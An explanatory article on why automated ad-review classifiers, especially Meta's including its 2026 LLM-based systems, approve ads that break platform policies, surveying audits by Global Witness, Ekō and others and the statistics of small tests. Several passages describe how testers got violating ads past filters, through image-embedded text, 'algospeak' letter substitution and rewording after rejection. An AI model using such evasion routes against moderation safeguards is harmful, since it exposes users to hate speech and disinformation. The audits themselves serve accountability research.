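# Why automated policy classifiers pass content that people would flag

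## What happens between a written policy and an approved ad?

Content moderation means checking what people publish on an online platform against the platform's rules and acting on whatever breaks them. On the largest platforms, software does most of this work because no staff could read every post and advertisement. A *written policy* is a published rule, in ordinary language, that sets out what content a platform forbids. A *policy classifier* is software that reads an item and scores or labels it as breaking a policy or not.

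Platforms sometimes approve ads that their written policies prohibit. Campaign groups and researchers have checked for this by submitting ads that plainly break the rules, recording the platform's decision, and withdrawing the ads before they run. In many of these audits, called *ad tests*, the platform approved a large share of the ads. Advertising suits this kind of check because a platform reviews an ad before showing it and tells the advertiser the outcome. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has described its review process in several public documents, but in more detail for posts than for ads.

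### One ad, from submission to decision

Suppose an advertiser submits an ad to Facebook with a short text that calls the members of a religious minority vermin. The ad also has a photograph and a link to a website, and the advertiser asks Facebook to show it to adults in one country. The written policy clearly prohibits this ad. Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* forbids ads that attack people based on protected characteristics, including religious affiliation. Ads must also comply with the Community Standards, the rules for ordinary posts.

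Meta's review starts automatically before an ad runs and usually ends within 24 hours. Meta says it relies "primarily on automated tools". The check may cover the images, video and text, the targeting (the audience the advertiser has chosen) and the landing page (the page that opens when someone clicks the ad). Any of these can break a rule on its own. For example, a beer ad with unobjectionable text can still violate the policy because the advertiser has aimed it at people under 18. Meta also looks at the account behind the ad and may restrict that account.

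An older document, Meta (2022), gives a clearer account of what the software does with the text. Meta's artificial intelligence teams build general models that can recognise what is in a photo or understand text. Other teams then build more specific models on top of these, such as one that predicts whether a piece of content is hate speech. "A separate system", which Meta calls its enforcement technology, determines whether to delete the content, demote it or send it to people for review. Meta wrote this about posts, but an ad needs the same two steps, since a prediction alone neither approves nor rejects it.

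A classifier typically outputs a score, such as a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the estimated chance of a violation. The platform sets a *threshold*, the score above which it acts. Suppose two platforms use the same written policy and the same classifier, which gives the ad about the religious minority a score of 0.7. The platform with a threshold of 0.6 will reject the ad, and the platform with a threshold of 0.9 will approve it.

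A platform can also set a lower threshold for human review. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, when the company's technology cannot classify a post with confidence, the post goes to reviewers with the right subject and language expertise, who can pass it on to more senior specialists. Meta orders the reviewers' queue by how severe the possible harm is, how quickly the content is spreading and how likely it is to violate a policy. It is unclear how this ordering would apply to ads, since an ad that has not yet run cannot have spread.

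People seem to review ads late in the process, if at all. In a 2021 explanation quoted by Social Media Today, Facebook described ad review as "largely automated", with staff who build and train the systems and "in some cases" review ads by hand. In another passage, quoted by Innovation Village, Facebook said it relied on people more heavily when an advertiser asked for a second review, and was looking for ways to automate that too. Advertisers ask for a second review after a rejection and have no reason to ask for one when a violating ad is approved, so this route brings wrongful rejections to human reviewers but not wrongful approvals.

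Meta may review an approved ad again once it is live, users can report it, and the company can reject it at any time. Meta also concedes that its review "may not detect all policy violations".

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A review system can make two kinds of error. A *miss*, or false negative, is violating content that it lets through, and the *miss rate* is the share of all violating content that it misses. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is permitted content that it flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of all permitted content that it flags. The two rates have different denominators, so they are easy to confuse with other percentages.

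The invented figures below show how one classifier scores 1,000 ads, 100 of which break the written policy, at two different thresholds. The platform rejects every ad that scores above the threshold.

| Threshold | Violating ads rejected | Violating ads approved (misses) | Permitted ads rejected (false alarms) | Permitted ads approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 9 | 891 |

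Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent but increases the miss rate from 20 per cent to 50 per cent. The total number of errors falls from 65 to 59, because permitted ads far outnumber violating ones and so even a small change in the false-alarm rate affects the total. A platform could therefore truthfully report that its system makes fewer mistakes, even though it approves two and a half times as many violating ads.

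Meta publicly announced such an adjustment in January 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content". He called this a trade-off and said Meta would "catch less bad stuff". The filters would focus on illegal content and severe violations, and the company would wait for users to report lesser ones. Meta also said it would more often require several reviewers to agree before removing content, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Zuckerberg was talking about what people post, so his statement is not evidence that Meta changed its thresholds for ads. Internal documents that Reuters described in 2025 put Meta's threshold for banning advertisers it suspects of fraud at 95 per cent certainty.

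### Meta's shift to AI enforcement in 2026

Meta's classifiers were already a form of artificial intelligence, but in 2026 the company changed the type of model and the share of decisions it hands to the model. In March Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside companies for content review. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), dated 19 March, states that the company's written policy, the Community Standards, is not changing, only the way the company enforces it.

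According to the same document, Meta compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and moves to "AI-first enforcement" only once the system has consistently beaten the existing methods in all of its tests. People still write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and make the highest-stakes decisions, such as the final ruling on a user's appeal against losing an account.

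In May 2025, Meta claimed in a quarterly report that language models were performing better than people "for select policy areas" (WYSU, 2025). According to its March 2026 announcement, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did in early tests, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught before. Meta also reported that views of ads with scams and other serious violations fell by 7 per cent after broader testing of one system. That is a real reduction if it holds up, but Meta did not give the starting level, and the figure measures views of ads, so it cannot be converted into a miss rate.

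Meta also says that the new systems work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, whereas the older ones covered about 80 languages. This matters for *low-resource languages*, which have little text and little labelled data for training software. A language can have tens of millions of speakers and still be low-resource. A system covers a language once it can process text in it, but it may still miss a much larger share of violations in that language than in English.

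heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reported that by the summer language models had taken over more than half of all human review requests, and that Meta aimed to reach nine in ten for certain content types by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, dropped the limit to certain content types and presented a share of tasks as a share of staff. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) confirms that the plan also covers advertising. Critics inside the company told the Financial Times that the rollout was too fast, that the models blocked harmless content and that Meta lacked adequate measures of their performance, but Meta rejected the criticism.

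The dispute returned in November, when Meta employees complained to The Guardian. They said the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up, according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) adds a count from the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The count depends on who reports to the group, and some of the takedowns may have been correct. The complaints are also mainly about false alarms, whereas ad tests look for misses, though a system can make both kinds of error.

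Meta answered that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10 per cent more violations. The Financial Times had reported the same two figures in June, according to heise online. If the figures are right, the models are an improvement on the reviewers they replace, but the figures don't show how many violations the models still miss. If human reviewers catch 50 violating items out of 100, a system that finds 10 per cent more catches 55 and misses 45. An average across policies and languages can also hide a poor result in any one of them.

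Other figures from the company have a similar limitation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1 per cent of all the content that users produce on Facebook and Instagram, but no one would think of removing the vast majority of that content. In the second row of the table above, false alarms are 0.9 per cent of all ads but 15 per cent of rejections (9 of 59). Meta also says it removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92 per cent of them before anyone reported them. Neither number includes scam ads that Meta never found.

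The Oversight Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcome the prospect of better moderation in low-resource languages but warn that AI systems still have trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They urge Meta to publish its test results so that outsiders can see how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

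### Plain and disguised content

Descriptions of ad tests often use the word "adversarial", which can mislead. In computer security, it tends to suggest an input that someone has altered so that software misreads it. Meta uses "adversarial actors" in roughly this sense, for drug sellers and scammers who keep changing their tactics. In audits, *adversarial content* more broadly means violating content that someone deliberately submits to a review system, whether in plain words or disguised.

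Most ad tests have used plainly worded ads. The ad about the religious minority hides nothing, but it is still adversarial in this sense if a researcher submits it to see what will happen. Meta's *Circumventing systems* policy treats disguising an ad's content or landing page from reviewers as a separate violation. An advertiser's ingenuity may explain why a platform misses disguised content, but not why it misses a violation stated openly.

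### Four places where a violating ad can get through

*Enforcement fidelity* is how closely a system's decisions, and its reasons for them, match the written policy. The definition includes reasons because a system can make the right decision for the wrong ones. If a classifier rejects the example ad only because it contains the word "vermin", it will probably approve a version that makes the same attack in other words, and it may reject an ad for pest control.

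An ad that violates the written policy can be approved because the classifier learned a rule that differs from the policy, because it misclassifies the ad's language, because the ad's score falls short of the threshold for flagging, or because a human reviewer makes a mistake. The advertiser receives the same approval in each case.

The classifiers that Meta described in 2022 learn from thousands of decisions by reviewers. They pick up patterns that separate what reviewers removed from what they left up, and these patterns may differ from the written policy. Meta gives an example of three nearly identical images. The first carries a false health headline, the second is a screenshot of the first, and the third changes two small words, which makes the headline true. A person sees at once that only the third is acceptable, while software that relies on visual similarity will tend to treat all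 three alike. The learned patterns can also be out of date, because a new policy takes time to reach every part of the enforcement system.

Language is a separate problem, though it also arises in the classifier. The software may catch a violation in an English sentence but miss it in a direct Amharic translation, because it has had far fewer Amharic examples to learn from.

A classifier may correctly give an ad a high score, but the platform will still approve the ad if the score is below the threshold for flagging it. Someone sets that threshold by deciding how many false alarms to accept, so better analysis of the text would not necessarily prevent this kind of miss.

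Finally, a person may review the ad and pass it, out of haste or because the instructions are unclear. Since Meta trains its systems on reviewers' decisions, the systems can learn a mistake that reviewers make often enough. Reviewer training also affects Meta's statistics. Its estimate of how common adult nudity and sexual activity is on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent in late 2025. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples.

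## What have tests of ad review found?

Since 2022, campaign groups and researchers have run more than fifteen ad tests on Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter). In most of them, at least one platform approved all or nearly all of the ads that broke its rules. A few platforms rejected all such ads, mainly in the United States and Britain, and the same platform sometimes did well in one country and badly in another.

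### Why auditors submit ads

Global Witness, the campaign group that has run most of these tests, explains its method in *‘Now is the time to kill’*, an account of a 2022 test in Ethiopia. If a researcher posts hate speech to see whether Facebook removes it, people may read and share it before the platform acts. A researcher can avoid this by submitting the hate speech as an ad and setting a publication date far enough ahead to leave time to withdraw it.

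An ad also gets a definite decision, but when a post stays up, an outsider can't tell whether the software passed it or hasn't examined it yet.

Global Witness also says that Facebook holds ads to an "even stricter" standard than ordinary posts, and concludes that if Facebook cannot detect hate speech in ads, it is even less likely to detect it in posts. This does not quite follow, because a stricter written policy prohibits more but does not make the software better at finding violations. Users can also report a post, whereas nobody outside the company sees a test ad.

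### The Ethiopian test in detail

Ethiopia's civil war began in November 2020. Facebook called the country one of its highest priorities and said it had hired more Amharic speakers and had technology to identify Amharic hate speech automatically. Global Witness tested this claim with Foxglove, a legal non-profit, and the Ethiopian researcher Dagim Afework Mekonnen.

Dagim collected 12 of the worst examples of Amharic hate speech posted on Facebook. Local monitoring groups had already reported all 12 to the platform. Seven had since disappeared and five were still online. The researchers chose equal numbers of posts against the Amhara, the Oromo and the Tigrayans, Ethiopia's three main ethnic groups. None used coded language. Some directly urged readers to kill people, starve them or drive them out of an area, and others compared people to animals.

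The researchers made each item into an image, with the text on a plain background, and did not label the ads as political. Facebook approved all 12, and the researchers then deleted them. The image format slightly complicates the result, because software must extract the words from an image before it can classify them. An ad could pass because the software failed to read the text or because it read the text and misjudged it.

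A Meta spokesperson said the ads "shouldn't have been approved in the first place" and that machines and people both make mistakes. A week later, the researchers submitted two more real examples of Amharic hate speech, and Facebook approved both within hours.

Later tests have largely followed this design. Its main strength is that the company itself agreed that each item broke the rule, which is the point in dispute in many moderation cases. The test also used existing posts, so if Facebook had removed the seven missing ones itself, a system that compared new ads with removed posts could have caught those seven without understanding any Amharic.

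### Tests in which platforms approved almost everything

Global Witness began this series in March 2022 with Myanmar. According to its review of the ten tests it ran that year, Facebook approved all eight ads the group submitted in Burmese that incited violence against the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority. The group took the wording from real examples in the findings of a United Nations fact-finding mission.

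Facebook had promised or had strong reason to do better in Burmese and Amharic, but both languages have comparatively little training data. Norway is a useful comparison because it is a rich country and the test there included English. On 6 and 7 October 2022, Global Witness and another campaign group, SumOfUs, submitted 12 ads to Facebook, including three quotations from the manifesto of the far-right terrorist Anders Behring Breivik. Other ads attacked immigrants and LGBTQ people, spread false health claims or promoted extreme dieting to teenagers. Facebook approved all 12 ads. Global Witness later specified in a complaint to the Oversight Board that nine were in Norwegian and three in English.

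Three English ads are too few to estimate a miss rate for English, but they suggest that an unfamiliar language is not the only cause of misses. A test in Kenya the same year, in which Facebook eventually approved ten English ads and ten Swahili ones, supports this. The Norwegian ads also covered several policies, so the result does not depend on a weakness in any single rule.

In 2023, Global Witness ran two tests in South Africa with the Legal Resources Centre, a South African public interest law firm, extending the method to several platforms and to translations of the same ads. For the first, Global Witness (2023) wrote ten ads against foreigners in English, drawing on real content, and translated all ten into Afrikaans and nine into both Xhosa and Zulu. The group submitted the resulting 38 ads to Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Some called on the police to kill migrants.

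TikTok and YouTube approved all 38. Facebook approved 36, rejecting one ad in English and Afrikaans but approving the same ad in Xhosa and Zulu. This is a cleaner comparison of languages than one between countries, because the message, platform and target country stay the same. But it is only one ad, and Facebook approved the other nine in English as well.

In the second South African test, later in 2023, Global Witness used ten ads that abused women journalists, each in the same four languages. The ads drew on abuse that journalists had received, including calls for violence against them, and came with video that also broke the platforms' rules. The group added X to the platforms it tested, so each of the four received 40 ads.

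Meta and TikTok approved all 40 ads within 24 hours. X approved all but two English ads, which it halted after the researchers had run further tests on its approval process. YouTube also approved all 40, but gave 21 of them a "limited" status, meaning they could run but YouTube considered them suitable for only some audiences.

TikTok said afterwards that its software had correctly flagged the ads but a human moderator had overruled it. Testers see only the final decision, so without TikTok's explanation the result would have looked like a failure of the classifier.

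### Rejections for a different reason

Ekō, a group that campaigns on corporate accountability, has run two similar tests. In the first, it worked with India Civil Watch International to submit 22 ads in five languages to Meta during India's general election in May 2024. Each ad included a picture made with common AI image tools, showing, for example, burning places of worship or voting machines. Ekō's *Meta fails to stop violent and inflammatory AI-generated ads targeting Indian voters* (2024) reports that Meta approved 14 ads within 24 hours and three more after the researchers made small changes.

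The Indian ads were more varied than the Ethiopian ones. Some called for the killing of Muslims or the execution of an opposition leader, which Meta's written policy plainly prohibits. Others promoted conspiracy theories about political parties, and whether the policy covers those is more debatable. Ekō also objected that Meta approved the ads during the legally required pause in election advertising before voting. That is a separate failing from missing hate speech, because the pause applies to election ads whether or not they are hateful.

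Ekō ran its second test just before the German federal election of February 2025. The group submitted ten ads in German to Meta and to X, with AI-generated images that included a burning synagogue. The ads described immigrants as vermin or disease, or urged violence against Muslims and Jews. heise online's *Before the election* judged that most of the content was probably illegal in Germany.

Meta approved five of the ten ads, and X approved all ten. Swindle adds in *X, Meta Approved Antisemitic and Anti-Muslim Ads Targeting German Voters Before Election* that Meta took up to 12 hours, while X scheduled the ads instantly. Because X's approval was instant, it is doubtful that a person looked at the ads there.

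Meta rejected five of the ten ads, but none of the rejections cited hate speech or incitement to violence. According to the passage of Ekō's report that Swindle quotes, Meta rejected the five because they might count as ads about social issues, elections or politics, for which it has extra requirements. If those were the real reasons, Meta did not recognise the hate speech in any of the ten ads, and its miss rate was 100 per cent rather than 50.

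A Meta spokeswoman replied that the company's systems had detected and disabled the advertiser's page before Meta learned of the research. Meta's checks on accounts may therefore have limited the damage from its decisions about individual ads. But Meta had already approved half of the ads before disabling the page, and an advertiser with an older or more convincing page might have lasted longer.

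The same problem arose in Brazil before the 2026 presidential election. Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) reports that Facebook approved eight election ads, held seven for identity verification, and rejected none as disinformation.

### Tests that platforms passed

YouTube gave the first strong result in a test run before the US midterm elections of November 2022 by Global Witness and Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research team at New York University. They wrote ten ads in English and ten in Spanish and submitted all 20 to YouTube, Facebook and TikTok. Half of the ads gave false voting information, such as the wrong election date, and half tried to discredit the election. They aimed the ads at five closely contested states, used dummy accounts and did not declare the ads as political.

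Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* reports that YouTube rejected half of the ads within a day and all of them within a few days. YouTube also banned the channel that hosted them, but the researchers' Google Ads account stayed active. A researcher who stopped checking after 24 hours would have recorded only half of the rejections.

TikTok, which prohibits all political ads, approved 18 of the 20 ads. It rejected only the English and Spanish versions of a claim that voters had to be vaccinated against covid. Facebook approved between 20 and 50 per cent, depending on the language and which of the two rounds is counted. Global Witness' *Facebook and TikTok fail to block deceptive ads* notes that Facebook approved the vaccination claim that TikTok had rejected. Since the wording was identical, this suggests that the two companies' systems differ in which deceptive ads they miss,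 not just in how many.

However, the researchers placed the YouTube ads from an account set up in the United Kingdom and the TikTok ads from one set up in the United States. YouTube may have been suspicious of a foreign, unverified account advertising about an American election. Cybersecurity for Democracy praised YouTube only for its handling of blatant disinformation in ads posted from outside the United States.

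YouTube's success also did not carry over to Brazil. Global Witness ran a test there at the same time with very similar false claims, and YouTube approved every ad. A shortage of data is an unlikely explanation, because there is an enormous amount of Portuguese text online. Global Witness concluded that YouTube could detect this content when it chose to. That is plausible, but an outsider can't tell whether YouTube made too little effort or, say, its classifier had learned American voting rules but not Brazilian ones.

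Facebook improved somewhat in Brazil after a warning. In August 2022 it approved all ten of the Portuguese election ads that Global Witness submitted. After the group told the company, Facebook still approved between 20 and 50 per cent of the ads in later rounds, according to Cybersecurity for Democracy. Global Witness found that in the last round Facebook approved some ads it had previously rejected.

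A separate American test in 2022 used real death threats against election workers. The researchers submitted ten ads in English and ten in Spanish on the day before the midterms and on election day. YouTube and TikTok suspended the test accounts. Judging by the percentages in Global Witness' complaint, Facebook approved nine of the English ads and six of the Spanish ones. TikTok stopped the death threats but had missed nearly all of the false election claims in the other test, so a platform's result for one policy is a poor guide to its result for another.

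Two years later, before the British general election of July 2024, Global Witness (2024) and the news organisation Democracy for Sale submitted a set of four ads to TikTok and YouTube. They did so from Brazil, Denmark and Kenya as well as the UK, to test whether the platforms would stop foreign interference. One ad claimed to come from an invented election authority and threatened people who tried to vote without a special driving licence. Both platforms rejected every ad or suspended the account.

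YouTube prohibits election misinformation, so a reviewer has to decide whether a claim is false. TikTok prohibits any reference to an election in an ad, so a classifier only has to recognise the subject. A rejection by TikTok is therefore weaker evidence that its system can identify a false claim.

YouTube approved every election disinformation ad in a test in India, but later the same year it caught 14 of 16 in Ireland, where TikTok caught none. According to Global Witness, enforcement is generally stronger in Europe and the United States than in Africa, Asia and South America. This pattern holds for YouTube but less well for the other platforms. Facebook approved every test ad in Norway, X approved every one in Germany, and TikTok did badly in both the United States and Ireland.

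### The improvement before the 2024 US election

In September 2024 Global Witness tested the same three platforms in the United States again, with eight ads. The ads contained false claims about who could vote and how, and some encouraged political violence. This time the researchers lightly disguised the text by replacing some letters with numbers and symbols, a trick known as "algospeak". In that respect, the test was harder for software than the 2022 one.

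Facebook approved one ad, which claimed that only people with a valid driving licence could vote, and TikTok approved four. Oremus (2024) reported in The Washington Post that TikTok rejected the ads that named a candidate and approved those that did not, including ads meant to discourage people from voting. TikTok's system may have relied on candidates' names to decide whether an ad was political. This would catch many ordinary campaign ads but miss a false claim about voting rules that named no candidate.

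Press accounts of YouTube's result differ. Oremus wrote that YouTube rejected four ads, paused the account pending proof of the researchers' identity, and never reviewed the other four. Ortutay (2024), in *Watchdog says TikTok approved ads with election misinformation*, wrote that YouTube approved four but let none of them run. Both agree that no ad was cleared to run and that nobody knows what would have happened if the researchers had provided identification.

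TikTok approved 50 per cent of the ads, down from 90 per cent in 2022, and Facebook approved 12.5 per cent, down from between 20 and 50 per cent. Ortutay reports that Global Witness credited the companies, and Facebook in particular, with better moderation. The improvement is encouraging, especially given the disguised text, but its size is uncertain because the ads differed from those in 2022 and one decision in a set of eight changes the result by 12.5 percentage points.

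Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, told Oremus that the test was helpful for judging whether platforms recognise a political ad. In her view, it did not show how well they would judge the ad's content, since many platforms do not check content before an ad runs. Her objection applies less to Facebook, because Meta says it reviews images, text and video in advance.

### Violating ads that ran in 2026

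Two audits from 2026 examined ads that real advertisers had placed, rather than ads submitted as tests. They help answer the suspicion that a platform approves violating ads only when researchers set out to embarrass it.

Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) identified more than 300 ads with this imagery on Facebook and Instagram that year. Most showed a photograph of a child altered with AI, and several came from Meta's advertising partners in China. The ads reached more than 29,000 people, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026). Meta had removed about half of them by 1 September and took down the rest after it received an alert.

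Few rules are as clear as this one, yet these ads passed the initial review and ran. Meta's later checks caught about half, which supports the company's point that review continues after approval. The audit cannot provide a miss rate because nobody outside Meta knows how many similar ads the company initially rejected.

Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues monitored political advertising in Hungary before the April 2026 parliamentary election. In *The Enforcement Gap*, they documented what they call apparent systemic failures of enforcement. Such monitoring can reveal that forbidden ads are running, while an ad test can record the review decision on each ad.

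### Results by platform and language

The table counts an ad as approved if the platform cleared it to run, even if it later suspended the account. Some testers published only percentages, which the table converts to numbers of ads. Adding up the rows would not give a platform's overall miss rate, because the testers chose different content in each country.

| Year | Country | Platform | Language | Ads submitted | Ads approved |
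|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Myanmar | Facebook | Burmese | 8 | 8 |
| 2022 | Ethiopia | Facebook | Amharic | 12, then 2 | 12, then 2 |
| 2022 | Kenya | Facebook | English, Swahili | 20 | 20 (the English ads after edits) |
| 2022 | Brazil, first test | Facebook | Portuguese | 10 | 10 |
| 2022 | Norway | Facebook | Norwegian, English | 12 | 12 |
| 2022 | US, election claims | Facebook | English, Spanish | 20 | 5, then 7 in a second round |
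| 2022 | US, election claims | TikTok | English, Spanish | 20 | 18 |
| 2022 | US, election claims | YouTube | English, Spanish | 20 | 0 |
| 2022 | US, death threats | Facebook | English, Spanish | 20 | 15 |
| 2022 | US, death threats | TikTok, YouTube | English, Spanish | 20 each | Accounts suspended |
| 2023 | South Africa, first test | Facebook | English, Afrikaans, Xhosa, Zulu | 38 | 36 |
| 2023 | South Africa, first test | TikTok, YouTube | English, Afrikaans, Xhosa, Zulu | 38 each | 38 each |
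| 2023 | South Africa, second test | Facebook, TikTok | English, Afrikaans, Xhosa, Zulu | 40 each | 40 each |
| 2023 | South Africa, second test | YouTube | English, Afrikaans, Xhosa, Zulu | 40 | 40 (21 with limits) |
| 2023 | South Africa, second test | X | English, Afrikaans, Xhosa, Zulu | 40 | 38 |
| 2024 | India | Meta | Five languages | 22 | 14, then 3 more after changes |
| 2024 | UK | TikTok, YouTube | English | Set of 4 each, from four countries | 0 |
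| 2024 | US | Facebook | English | 8 | 1 |
| 2024 | US | TikTok | English | 8 | 4 |
| 2024 | US | YouTube | English | 8 | 0 cleared to run (accounts of 4 differ) |
| 2025 | Germany | Meta | German | 10 | 5 |
| 2025 | Germany | X | German | 10 | 10 |
| 2026 | Brazil | Facebook | Portuguese | 15 (1 of them harmless) | 8 |

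## What does an approval or a rejection prove?

Meta has answered ad tests in much the same way since 2022. It said the reports on the American midterm test "were based on a very small sample of ads" and were not representative, given how many political ads it reviews every day. It added that it reviews ads in several layers, both before and after they go live. *Facebook falha em filtrar anúncio com desinformação eleitoral, diz ONG* (Moura, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta gave nearly the same reply to a new test in Brazil and pointed out that no user had seen the ads.

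Meta's argument about the size of the sample is weaker than its arguments about the choice of ads and the later checks.

### How much a dozen ads can show

The precision of a sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population it is drawn from. Twelve test ads are as informative about a platform that reviews a million ads a day as about one that reviews ten thousand. The number of ads Meta reviews is therefore not a reason to dismiss a test, although twelve ads is still a small sample.

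Suppose Facebook approves a fixed share, p, of all ads like those in the Ethiopian test, where it approved 12 of 12. The chance of 12 approvals in a row is then p¹². If p were 50 per cent, Facebook would approve all 12 ads in one of every 4,096 tests. If p were 80 per cent, it would do so in about 7 per cent of tests, and if p were 90 per cent, in about 28 per cent.

Statisticians usually report a 95 per cent *confidence interval*, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in at least 95 of 100 repeated samples. Here it runs from about 74 to 100 per cent. The lower end is the approval rate at which all 12 ads would be approved only 2.5 per cent of the time. The result is very hard to reconcile with a system that catches most ads of this kind.

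A mixed result gives a much less precise estimate. Meta approved five of ten ads in Germany, which gives an interval of about 19 to 81 per cent for the share of such ads that its system misses.

| Ads approved | 95% confidence interval for the approval rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 17% |
| 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% |
| 8 of 14 | 29% to 82% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
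| 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% |

Global Witness' *Appeal to the Meta Oversight Board on widespread and repeated failures* (2023) defends small tests without using statistics. The group argues that even one small test is a stark sign of failure when the platform approves a large proportion of the ads, and that its own tests include more than 100 ads in total. The first point is right for lopsided results like the Ethiopian one, but it doesn't help interpret a test in which the platform approved five out of ten ads.

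Global Witness also argues that outsiders cannot submit many more ads, because they would need many Facebook accounts, which Meta forbids. Recruiting volunteers to post the ads is a partial solution. *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (Matias, Hounsel and Feamster, 2021) describes a test of Facebook and Google during the 2018 US midterms, in which software generated 477 ads and a team of volunteers posted them. Those ads were harmless, but volunteers who posted calls for murder could lose their accounts and might break the law.

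### What the interval leaves out

An interval applies only to ads like those the testers chose. Global Witness deliberately chose blatant violations, so its sets are not a random sample of the ads that people submit to Facebook.

In the theoretical paper *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Meta researchers Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) argue that results from one "declared slice" of decisions do not carry over to another. Decisions in a slice share the same period, policy area, market, language, part of the product, model version and enforcement route. By that standard, a test of Amharic hate speech in 2022 cannot establish how Facebook treats Spanish election ads, or how it treats Amharic hate speech after a change of model. The standard equally limits what Meta's own averages across many policies and languages can show.

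Agarwal and colleagues also point out that a confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample. If testers misread the written policy and submitted permitted ads, the interval would be just as narrow and the conclusion would be wrong. This risk is small for the tests in Ethiopia and Norway, because Meta agreed after both that it should not approve such ads. In its reply to the 2026 Brazilian test, as Moura quotes it, Meta neither accepted nor disputed that the ads broke its rules.

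The calculation also assumes that each decision is independent. When YouTube and TikTok suspended the accounts in the American test of ads containing death threats, a single decision about an account determined the outcome for 20 ads. The table's interval for 0 of 20 would be far too narrow in that case.

A miss rate also doesn't measure how common violating ads are. Suppose a platform misses 90 per cent of ads that call for ethnic killing. It would approve nine a year if advertisers submitted ten, and 9,000 if they submitted 10,000. An ad test doesn't measure how many such ads advertisers submit, because the testers wrote the test ads themselves.

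Global Witness replies that it doesn't matter whether its ads are typical. It hopes such extreme speech is rare, and thinks Meta should detect it anyway. This is a good defense of the ads as a test of whether Meta enforces a particular rule, but not as a measure of how much hate speech Facebook's users see.

Even an unrepresentative set of examples can prove a minimum number of misses. Agarwal and colleagues argue this about posts that a platform removes after users report them. Users don't report a representative selection of posts, so the reports are a bad basis for estimating how many violations the platform missed. But each confirmed report identifies a real miss, so the platform missed at least that many. Similarly, in ad tests, approving an ad that broke the rules is a miss, however the testers chose the ad.

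### Checks after an ad goes live

An ad test ends when the researchers withdraw the ads, so it can measure only the checks before publication. Meta is right that later checks might have caught some of the ads. Global Witness answers that an ad can do harm as soon as it is live, and that Meta should detect such clear violations before then.

The group looked for evidence on the later checks in ads that real advertisers had placed. Global Witness and NetLab's *Appeal to the Meta Oversight Board on repeated failures by Meta* (2023) reports searches of Meta's public ad library by NetLab, a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. NetLab found 160 ads about the integrity of Brazil's electoral system that ran between 26 June and 31 July 2022, and judged that 27 of them attacked the system. On 16 August, Meta announced that it would prohibit ads questioning the legitimacy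 of the election. NetLab found 14 more ads attacking the system in the second half of that month.

These ads ran, so the initial review did not stop them. They are weaker evidence about the later checks, because Global Witness and NetLab do not report how long each ad stayed up. An ad test records the same approval for an ad that Meta removes after ten minutes and one that runs for a month, although these are very different failures.

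### Kenya: rejected for bad grammar

A rejection can be misleading too, because an ad that breaks a serious rule may be rejected for breaking a trivial one.

In June 2022, two months before Kenya's general election, Global Witness and Foxglove submitted ten ads in English and ten in Swahili to Facebook. The ads called for rape, slaughter and beheading. Nation's *How undercover probe caught Facebook napping on Kenya elections* reports that the wording came from real hate messages, some of which had circulated during the violence after the 2007 election. Global Witness created an innocuous account with a page labelled as news media. It aimed the ads at adults of all ages, scheduled them several weeks ahead and did not label them as political.

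The group sent the ads in batches of three or four, according to VOA Zimbabwe's *Facebook Approved Hate Speech Calling for Ethnic Violence in Kenya*. It began with Swahili, where it expected weaker controls. Facebook approved every Swahili ad, often within a few hours. It rejected three English ads under its policy on grammar and profanity, and invited the group to amend them. Global Witness corrected the grammar and removed the swear words but left in the calls for violence, and Facebook approved all three. (Global Witness' own summary can be read as saying that Facebook first rejected all ten English ads, but Nation and VOA Zimbabwe both give the number as three.)

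Global Witness changed the grammar and the swearing in the rejected ads but kept the hateful message, and Facebook approved the resubmitted ads. The rejection notice alone would have proved less, because a platform may cite only one of several rules that an ad breaks. If Facebook had also recognised the hate speech, it would have had reason to reject the corrected ads too.

Facebook approved 17 of the 20 ads in the first round and rejected three. It was right to reject those three, but it applied the wrong rule, and there is no sign that it recognised hate speech in any of the ads. A tester who stopped after that round would have reported that Facebook caught three of the ads.

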